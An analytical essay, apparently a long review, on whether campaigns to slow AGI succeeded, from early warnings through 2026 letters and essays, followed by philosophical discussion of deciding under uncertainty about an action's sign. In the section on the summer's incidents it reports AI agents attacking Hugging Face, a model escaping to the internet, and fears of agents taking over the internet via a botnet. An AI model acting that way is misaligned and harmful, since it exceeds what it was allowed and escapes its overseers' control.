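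Sam Altman has come close to confirming the charge. In February 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, and he was looking back more than seven years. His May 2015 email to Musk, made public through a later lawsuit, is better evidence because he wrote it before OpenAI existed. In it he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should do it first.

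The email is consistent with the charge, since earlier that year Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. But it also shows he was reacting to a competitor. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so at least one rich company was already pursuing AGI.

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he began as a biologist and started working in AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that it would eventually speed up medical research. He said he came to understand the risks later and founded Anthropic in the hope of reducing them.

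Defenders of the early warnings reply that commercial interest would have produced such companies anyway. Google's purchase of DeepMind supports this view, as does the progress that Amodei noticed in 2014. But Google's executives reportedly wouldn't spend much more on language models until ChatGPT came out. Perhaps commerce would still have produced powerful AI, though later and through companies that weren't aiming at AGI. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI brought AGI forward by two years, and there was a one in three chance that nobody would have founded it without the warnings, then the warnings sped up AGI by eight months on average. The same writings also drew many people into alignment research, so the question in this example is whether that research was worth getting AGI eight months sooner.

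Even if the charge is true, it is weak evidence about what urging people not to speed up AGI would do today. The early writers seldom gave that advice, so the founders were hardly defying it. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, and Yudkowsky had founded his institute in 2000 partly in the hope of building it. Few entrepreneurs took AGI seriously then, so a warning could alert one of them to how powerful AI might be. By the end of 2026, after Anthropic's enormous share sale, entrepreneurs didn't need activists to tell them that.

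### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it. No leading lab paused, and Musk launched xAI that year.

The letter's effect on opinion is harder to judge. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Voters repeatedly told pollsters they were worried. The White House had obtained safety commitments from technology companies, regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules, and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI.

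In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. The letter came out during those months, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT was spreading throughout. In May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

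ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed both the letter's signatories and the people who answered Pew's questions, so concern would probably have risen without the letter. Some government activity had also begun earlier. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, for example, so the letter can at most have affected the law's final form. The White House commitments and the British summit came later and might owe more to the letter, but they may also have been responses to ChatGPT, which had just attracted 100 million users.

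The letter's immediate effect is hard to isolate because no poll asked the same question every day in the weeks around its publication. The closest evidence comes from an experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions. This is good evidence that warnings can change what people say in a survey, and that the commonly feared distraction from immediate harms is small. It can't show whether the change lasts for months or affects how anybody votes.

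The letter also drew criticism. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what models could do at the time. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, had meanwhile changed his aim from a six-month pause to "slowing down" through the British summit. He considered the White House commitments far too weak.

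The letter evidently failed to persuade Amodei, who still dismissed a 2023 pause in his first essay on pacing. He compared studying the alignment of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If the letter had changed his mind, he would probably have treated it more kindly. But people often forget where they first heard an idea they later adopt, and the letter had made the idea of a pause familiar.

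### A letter from inside the companies

Campaigners asked for much less in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They feared that AI might soon do most AI research by itself, and that competition would prevent any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI later, but did not ask for a slowdown that July.

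The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, though OpenAI did so cautiously. It said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

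The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees wanted AI to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hoped they wouldn't grow excessive. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argued that this was the letter's strength. The letter asked only for preparation, avoided the word "pause" and left out the worst dangers, which won over people who would have refused to sign anything stronger. The disadvantage is that a company can endorse such a letter without changing what it does.

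The letter also probably didn't change many employees' minds. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the evening the letter came out, and Zvi counted 1,224 the next day. More than nine in ten of the 1,224 had therefore signed by the first evening, which suggests that the organisers collected most of the names in advance from people who already agreed.

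A letter can matter even if it persuades nobody. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. Suppose that 1,000 engineers all want a slowdown, but each will say so in public only if she is sure that 500 colleagues agree. Nobody speaks, and each concludes from the silence that her view is unusual. A letter with 1,000 names would show each engineer that enough colleagues agree, which would make her willing to say so too.

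The letter's effect on the government is uncertain for another reason. Ten days after it appeared, the press reported a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. But the signatories wrote that they were building on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", so officials had begun something similar before they saw the letter.

### Amodei's essay and the summer's incidents

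By the time Amodei published his first essay on pacing, campaigners had competition from the AI systems themselves. The order of events in 2026 helps to separate the two influences:

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic asks the major labs to consider a coordinated pause | Campaign |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Incident |
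| 14 July | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind proposes a standards body to test frontier models | Campaign |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Incident |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their letter | Campaign |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its training | Restraint |
| Early September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns the public | Campaign |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Campaign |
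| Late September | OpenAI pauses again after another model reaches the internet | Restraint |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay and announces a training delay | Both |

Amodei's essay can't have started the slowdown. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) already thought the leading companies were "sort of paused", and compared the situation to a motor race in which everyone must follow the safety car (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that Altman agreed with the essay but added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

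Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of them a campaign: AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

However, some leaders wanted coordination before they knew about the attack. Anthropic made its request in June, and Hassabis published his plan two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Neither proposal led to a known pause in training, whereas OpenAI's August pause came about a month after the attack. The incidents seem to explain most of the restraint. The campaigns probably had more influence on what companies and politicians asked for once they were alarmed.

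The essay did win public support from other chief executives, including Musk and Hassabis, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to admit embedded evaluators. But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did only that could still use its strongest models to build stronger ones, which was Amodei's first concern.

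Earlier advocates may have helped him without his noticing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that the essay would go down well because Coxon's resignation had made safety a mainstream concern and the hacks had made the danger real. If so, the effects of the campaigns and the incidents can't simply be added together. Suppose these are the chances that a leading developer pauses training within a year:

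| | No serious incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 5% | 40% |
| Campaign | 8% | 60% |

With these invented numbers, a campaign adds only 3 percentage points in a quiet year but 20 in a year with a serious incident, so someone who judged it in a quiet year would call it a failure. There were both campaigns and incidents in 2026, which corresponds to the bottom right-hand cell, and nobody has observed the other cells for that year. The 2023 letter is a rough guide to the bottom left-hand cell. No serious incident accompanied it, and no leading lab paused.

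### Whether campaigns provoke national competition

Palladium predicts that lobbyists who convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future will get a military programme instead of a halt. The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Szilárd had already urged fellow physicists to keep nuclear results secret when, in August 1939, he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb. The United States went on to build its own. But Szilárd was asking for American research, so the bomb programme was much closer to his goal than a military AI programme would be to the goal of today's campaigners.

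President Trump's response to the calls for a slowdown only partly fits the prediction. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wants to stay ahead of China. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the opposition to AI and called fears about it overblown. He accepts that AI is powerful but not that it is especially dangerous, which is how Palladium expects governments to react. But campaigners probably didn't teach him to think this way, because his administration had published an AI plan called "Winning the Race" in 2025, more than a year before the essay.

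Beijing reacted badly too. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". He was responding to Amodei, who had written that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world and who supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could object to both without having any view on whether AI should slow down. Amodei needed to reassure Americans that they wouldn't lose their lead, but doing so gave Beijing a reason to distrust him.

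Later in September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel through which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. The reaction to the essay evidently didn't block this agreement, but the essay may have contributed nothing to it, since both governments had already planned the meeting. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, went further and argued for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models.

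Much of the American opposition to a slowdown depends on the belief that it would hand the lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, published techniques and leaked secrets. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait longer to learn from it, so the real gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or research would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and the argument is weaker if Chinese companies can steal unreleased models. If the argument is right, campaigners could answer Trump's objection without attacking China.

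### Who gains from a slowdown

Smaller companies complain that a freeze would protect the current leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if everybody stopped, the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that trailing companies would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

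Whether a freeze preserves the leaders' advantage depends on the rule. If it applied to everybody equally, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If it applied only to models stronger than today's best, the institute could keep working and catch up in about six months. The second rule protects competition better but brings more companies to the edge of dangerous capability at the same time, so campaigners who want both safety and competition have to choose how much of each to give up.

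Within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's renamed AI company, SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. They argue that the agreement makes their subscriptions worth less. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety.

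The lawsuit is the clearest documented case of a campaign causing its supporters trouble. The plaintiffs cited the July letter, including its phrase "intense competitive pressure", to show that coordination began months earlier. This may be a weak argument, because the signatories had asked the government for tools, not their employers for a secret deal. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about any conversation with a rival. The lawsuit could also eventually help the campaigners, because it strengthens their claim that companies need a law before they can slow down together. Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination would require government support.

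Other critics fear that companies will use the language of slowing down to avoid strict rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, liked much of Amodei's second essay. But he pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Researchers at the AI Futures Project warned that testing models case by case could give companies "a stamp of approval" while they continue dangerously. As a fair test, Bullock has suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

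### Party politics

A campaign can also backfire if it ties AI safety to one political party, since the other party may then oppose it on principle. In March 2026 the campaigners seemed to be avoiding this. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, ranged from the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America to the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

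By the end of the year, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Trump opposed any slowdown. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

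*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes signs of both division and cooperation in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was strengthening the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, and might proceed without her Republican co-author, who hadn't accepted the changes. But two Democrats and a Republican lead a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which already has more than two dozen members.

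In an NBC exit poll in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll is the best available evidence that the subject now affects elections, but it is poor evidence about campaigns to slow AGI. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of noise, water use and electricity bills. A voter worried about her power bill would have given the same answer as one worried about extinction, but she might support quite different laws, such as limits on where companies can build.

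Surveys could measure polarisation more directly. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that a proposal came from Amodei and the other half that the same proposal came from a panel of scientists, then compare Democrats' and Republicans' support. If Republicans supported it much less when told it was Amodei's, the campaign would need to change its spokesman more than its policy.

### Ideas that wait for a crisis

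A campaign that changes nothing for years may still give politicians a plan to use in a crisis. Dawn Song of Meta made this argument when she signed the July letter, saying that nobody can reliably build the necessary capabilities during a crisis and that "preparing before a crisis is the prudent path" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may be an example. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump had rejected a slowdown only days earlier, so it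 helped that a milder proposal was available.

But the accord is voluntary, and nothing in those provisions limits the speed of development. Trump also had other reasons to sign something that month. AI agents had attacked real companies, and an election was five weeks away. It is also unclear whether campaigners should welcome the agreement, which could lead to a law or let politicians claim that they have already dealt with the problem. After the essay, Karpf had asked whether the industry should police itself, and the government was letting it do so for the moment.

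There has been more progress on technical tools. In November, Pachocki proposed using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N words is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

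A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI published figures for its own base models, the versions before later training, and suggested that the measure could help the world understand and pace progress. If companies tested their models on the same secret text, they could in principle agree to limit how fast their perplexity falls. But this would not limit gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its base model.

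Pachocki signed the July letter asking for technical tools and proposed one four months later. The letter may have encouraged him, or he may have signed it because he was already thinking about the problem. His proposal also came after a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and a report on AI speeding up AI research had unsettled many people in the industry.

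On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). No major company had suggested anything like this in 2023. But in early December, Zvi was already reviewing OpenAI's next frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #197*.

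## How to choose when the direction of the effect is unknown

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action will do good or harm, which is a different problem from not knowing how much good it will do. Suppose a donor can't tell whether a school-meals charity will make 100 children healthier or 1,000. She can assume 100 and give if that is enough to justify the gift. If she can't tell whether the meals make children healthier or sicker, a cautious guess about the number doesn't help her, and a larger gift may only do more damage.

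Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has said that outside AI he can't remember anyone worrying that a startup might do more harm than good. He recalls an event at which the heads of top technology companies talked about wanting to create lots of externalities, meaning effects on people outside a transaction. They apparently assumed that such effects are always good, although the textbook example is pollution. The worry about doing harm is harder to avoid in AI, because an evaluation can stop a dangerous release or show a developer what to improve.

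### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used our ignorance of the distant future to argue against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* summarizes him as arguing that we have no idea what our actions will lead to in the long run, so we have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives us. Since an adequate ethical theory must guide us, he concludes that consequentialism isn't adequate. An online guide, *The Cluelessness Objection*, gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

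The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the effects of an act don't fade over time and that the distant ones don't cancel out. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. If an act has n independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the size of their total typically grows with the square root of n. A million effects of size 1 therefore usually leave a surplus of good or harm in the hundreds or more, which can easily outweigh the help to the old lady.

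Greaves's own reply uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but so might refusing to help her, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. If each has probability q and a dictator does harm D, the difference in expected harm is qD − qD = 0, so the choice depends only on the direct effect of helping her.

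This reasoning assumes that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. That principle leads to contradictions if it is applied everywhere. Suppose a friend is about to take a book from a shelf. Its cover is either red or not red, which suggests that the chance of red is one half, but it is also one of n colours, which suggests 1/n. Greaves concludes that the principle holds only in some cases, and thinks the old lady's case is clearly one of them. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) answers Lenman differently, arguing from statistics that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that we can recommend them without tracing every result.

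Greaves thinks other cases, which she calls complex, are much harder. There are reasons to expect one option's indirect effects to be substantially better, different reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children from malaria, but this also changes the size of the population, which could help or harm everyone else by more than the direct benefit. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't mirror images of the arguments that it has too few, so we can't just assume the odds are 50–50.

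Speeding up AGI is a complex case. The reasons against it include less time for safety research and lawmaking. The reasons for it include a smaller overhang, a better chance that a careful developer finishes first, and the lives that a well-behaved AGI might save. These effects work through quite different mechanisms, and each might be large. There are also simple unknowns, such as whom an engineer will meet on her way to a new job, but she can ignore those for the reason Greaves gives.

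Complex cases are also common. Greaves points out that people face them when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and most choose without much anguish. She suspects that would-be donors who feel paralysed are either overreacting or troubled by something she hasn't identified. People who worry about AI might reasonably ask whether the same is true of them.

### Imprecise probabilities

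Some philosophers respond to such cases by using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If an action does 10 units of good with probability p and 10 units of harm otherwise, its expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Suppose the evidence supports any p from 40% to 60%. The expected value then runs from −2 to +2, whereas doing nothing is worth 0. The range doesn't always include zero:

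| Chance of benefit | Possible gain | Possible loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 10 | 10 | −2 to +2 |
| 55% to 95% | 10 | 10 | +1 to +9 |
| 40% to 60% | 30 | 10 | +6 to +14 |
| 40% to 60% | 10 | 30 | −14 to −6 |

In the second row, the person knows much less about the size of the effect than in the first, but she still knows she should act. In the last two rows, she can't say whether benefit is more likely than harm, but she can still decide because the stakes are so unequal. Uncertainty about the direction of the overall effect is a problem only when the range of possible expected values includes both positive and negative numbers.

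Greaves considers three rules for those cases. Under the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so in the first row the person may act or abstain. Under the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so she may do neither. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether she may act. Greaves tentatively considers the third rule the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel uncomfortable, because the person has to choose even though the rule doesn't settle whether her choice is permissible.

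In the first row, a small consideration, such as a slightly better salary to donate from, doesn't settle the choice. An extra unit of value changes the range from −2 to +2 into −1 to +3, which still includes both negative and positive values. If the two jobs were exactly equally good, that extra unit would be enough to decide between them. Here the person needs either a large new consideration or information that narrows the range.

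### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that the total consequences of an action include many outcomes that nobody has thought of, and others that people can describe only vaguely, such as "AI takes over". He calls this unawareness. In his view, it makes the situation worse than the calculations above suggest, because they assume that people can list the outcomes and are unsure only which will happen.

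His argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action to another for impartial reasons, counting everyone's interests equally, we need grounds to expect that a better-informed version of ourselves would give it a higher expected value.
- If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no such grounds.
- We do in fact understand them that coarsely.

He concludes that impartial concern for total consequences doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. In an earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he proposed a version of expected value that allows for unawareness, and argued that people can't use it to compare strategies.

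His evidence includes past considerations that turned a judgement from good to bad or back again. The dispute about speeding up AI has several. Delay looks good because it gives more time for safety research. Christiano's overhang argument then made some delay look useless or worse. Advice might also drive careful people out of a company, which counts against some kinds of restraint. Someone who had never heard of the last two considerations would have been confident without good reason, and there may well be a fourth that nobody has thought of yet.

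One reply is that people have to choose something anyway. DiGiovanni accepts this, but says that being forced to choose doesn't give them an impartial reason for either option. Another reply is that a person's best guess is probably at least slightly better than chance. He answers that the evidence that people guess well comes mostly from near-term forecasting and may not apply to superintelligence. People might also tend to notice the possibilities they find interesting rather than the ones that matter most.

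Critics also say that anyone who treats options as incomparable risks a loss for nothing. Suppose an engineer can't compare a job that pays a $1,000 signing bonus with a research grant. She swaps the job for the grant, then swaps the grant for the same job without the bonus. Neither swap was clearly a mistake, yet she has ended up $1,000 worse off. DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes she must judge each swap as if the earlier ones had never happened, which he finds much less plausible than his own premise. She could also avoid the loss by remembering what she started with.

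A harder question is how he keeps his argument from applying to every choice, since people lack exact models of their everyday choices too. He agrees that they can trust their judgement where they understand the mechanism well and have often succeeded in similar cases. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that he does not make clear how to tell a trustworthy best guess from a worthless one. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of the welfare of the whole universe.

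If DiGiovanni is right, neither the advocates of restraint nor the companies they criticise have an impartial justification for their position on acceleration. He thinks people can still be guided by compassion or honesty, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He also thinks it is worth being candid about one's reasons. Someone who works on AI risk only because nobody has offered her anything better will be more willing to change course than someone who believes she has considered everything.

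### Acting on a best guess

The simplest policy is to settle on one probability and act on it. In the example with equal stakes, an engineer who settles on 52% calculates an expected value of +0.4, so she goes ahead. Greaves takes seriously the possibility that rationality requires nothing more, in which case these decisions are not special.

The strongest objection is that the 52% estimate is arbitrary. An equally sensible colleague could say 48% and get −0.4, and neither could show the other to be wrong. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, so after a few years she knows whether her percentages are any good, but someone who guesses whether a paper made AGI safer may never find out. Over 100 such decisions, she would do 40 units of good in total if her guesses were right 52% of the time and 40 units of harm if they were right 48% of the time. Without a record of results,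 she couldn't tell which.

A best guess is good enough for a minor decision that she can reverse, since agonising over it would take more effort than it could save, but it is a poor basis for an irreversible decision. She can usually do better by looking for a version of the action that still looks good at 40%.

### Who has to prove their case

Conjecture proposes a different standard. Anyone who wants to advance capabilities for the sake of safety needs an "overwhelming" case, not just a convincing one. It compares such work to stealing, which most people accept may occasionally be necessary, but only on very strong evidence. It sets the bar this high partly because investors, journals and the press reward progress in capabilities, so people find arguments for it more easily than arguments against it, and partly because any group can push capabilities forward without the consent of others.

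Suppose "overwhelming" means 95% confidence that the work does more good than harm. By a simple expected-value calculation, a person should act when the probability that the work does more good than harm is greater than L/(G + L), where G is the possible gain and L the possible loss. This threshold is 95% if the loss is 19 times the gain. Requiring 95% confidence therefore makes sense for someone who thinks the possible loss is that much larger than the possible gain. It also makes sense for someone who thinks the available arguments are so biased that when she feels 95% sure, she should be only slightly more than 50% sure.

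Shah disputed the bias. He suggested that alignment researchers mostly feel other pressures, including discomfort at contributing to something that could end humanity and disapproval from friends who think they should work on safety. He also thought people had put far more effort into persuading these researchers to be cautious than to advance capabilities. More generally, he disliked talk of burdens of proof and wished people would argue for the claim itself. Conjecture answered that alignment researchers are part of wider society too, and that many of them work for companies that build advanced AI.

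Shah's objection is persuasive for an academic whose friends all fear AI, but much less so for an employee with shares in a frontier developer. A standard of proof that corrects for bias should be stricter for the employee. Conjecture's demand also depends on the assumption that restraint is the safe default. Another commenter asked what follows if catastrophe, from war or engineered diseases for example, is even more likely without AGI. Anyone who believed that would want strong evidence before agreeing to wait.

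### Moral constraints

Another commenter under Conjecture's essay thought Anthropic's work was probably good in expectation but said he wouldn't do it himself, partly because of "a broader set of moral intuitions". Conjecture found this puzzling. His position makes sense if he accepts constraints, or limits on what a person may do even for a good result. Many people believe, for instance, that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent.

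Such a constraint matters here even for small contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bringing AGI forward by a year adds two percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. Bringing it forward by one hour then adds about 0.0002 of a point. With eight billion people alive, that is roughly 18,000 deaths on average. An engineer who would refuse to risk 18,000 lives in any other job might refuse this one for the same reason.

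The calculation depends on whether earlier AGI raises or lowers the risk. If it lowers the risk by two percentage points a year, the same hour saves 18,000 lives. Rules against theft and lying forbid acts that people can recognise without a forecast, whereas accelerating AI is wrong only if it has bad effects. Someone can still give more weight to harm she does than to harm she fails to prevent, which favours abstaining when she can't tell whether accelerating AI would cause harm or prevent it. But the same principle applies to campaigners, because someone who persuades a careful engineer to resign is also acting, and shares responsibility if a careless one takes her place.

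Constraints are most useful for ruling out particular methods. A campaigner shouldn't exaggerate what a model can do, and an employee shouldn't help her company mislead the public about its tests. Both can know this without predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Choosing for everyone in the same position

If hundreds of people each carry on because their own refusal would change nothing, their combined effect may still be large. One proposed remedy is functional decision theory, under which a person chooses as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons as she does, because their choices will match hers.

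Suppose 20 investors could each fund a new AI company, and any five of them would be enough. One investor who refuses alone achieves nothing. But if all 20 reason alike, her decision in effect decides whether the company is funded. Tallinn has conceded that, from this point of view, it is fair to criticise him for investing in AI while fearing it.

Dai, who declined to invest in Anthropic, doesn't use the argument. He finds it very unclear how to apply such theories in practice, and his best guess is that human decisions are only minimally correlated in this way. People differ in their tolerance for risk, their moral views and their trust in a company's founders, all of which affect their choices. If only three of the other 19 investors would follow the first investor's reasoning, 16 remain and the company still gets its money. At least 15 would have to follow it for her refusal to make a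 difference.

The theory matters less to someone who gives public advice. If she persuades 16 investors to refuse, she has caused all 16 refusals without relying on any link between minds.

### Writing down when to leave

When people can't tell whether an action will help, they can sometimes start it and decide in advance what would make them stop. The employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 committed in writing to leave if certain events happened, or if in his best judgement certain other things had become true. For example, he would leave if the company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of its board, without a good replacement. He also wrote that he wouldn't count his pay, or the donations he had pledged, as reasons to stay.

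Another commenter asked what he would do if the trust kept its legal powers but the company's managers had most of the real influence over appointments. The main weakness of exit conditions is that a company rarely does exactly what they describe. It revises a policy through the proper procedure, or keeps a safeguard in name only, and the employee has to decide whether that counts after several years of earning a salary and making friends there. Exit conditions also don't prevent harm that happens before they apply. For example, an employee who resigns can't take back a method he has already published.

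A good condition has a date and depends on something an outsider could check. "I will leave if the company stops caring about safety" does neither. "I will leave if, by next December, no test has ever changed a release" is much harder to explain away, particularly if she has given a copy to a friend who works elsewhere.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-intentioned people can do harm when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Many Australians could have released wild rabbits in 1859, and it took only one to do the damage. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, released some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

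If N groups each have a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful action, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five groups each have a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The action would happen even if the other four groups judged correctly. If all five rely on the same report and always agree, the chance is only 20%.

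Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A sensible bidder allows for that, and a group should likewise ask what it would believe if it knew every other group had decided against acting. In their model, the value of an initiative varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the groups' errors in judging it. A lone group should act whenever its estimate is positive. If two groups could act, each should do so only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four groups the threshold rises to 1.

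An easier method is to hold or imagine a vote among those who could act, as an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* suggests (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). In the example with five groups, the chance of wrongly going ahead is about 6% if at least three must approve, compared with 67% if any group can act alone.

The draft also concedes that by the same reasoning Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, since most people with access presumably opposed a leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* presses this objection, arguing that dissenters have done a great deal of good, that society already punishes them heavily, and that people who want to prevent an action should argue about its specific harms. A commenter there offers a compromise, to "think unilaterally,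 act multilaterally". Another thinks the past is a poor guide because a single modern invention could do irreversible damage.

The model fits some advances in capability well. If five safety groups independently discover a powerful training method, one of them is likely to convince itself that publishing is harmless, and nobody can then undo the publication. The model fits a race between companies for profit less well, because it assumes that everyone wants the common good and disagrees only about how to achieve it.

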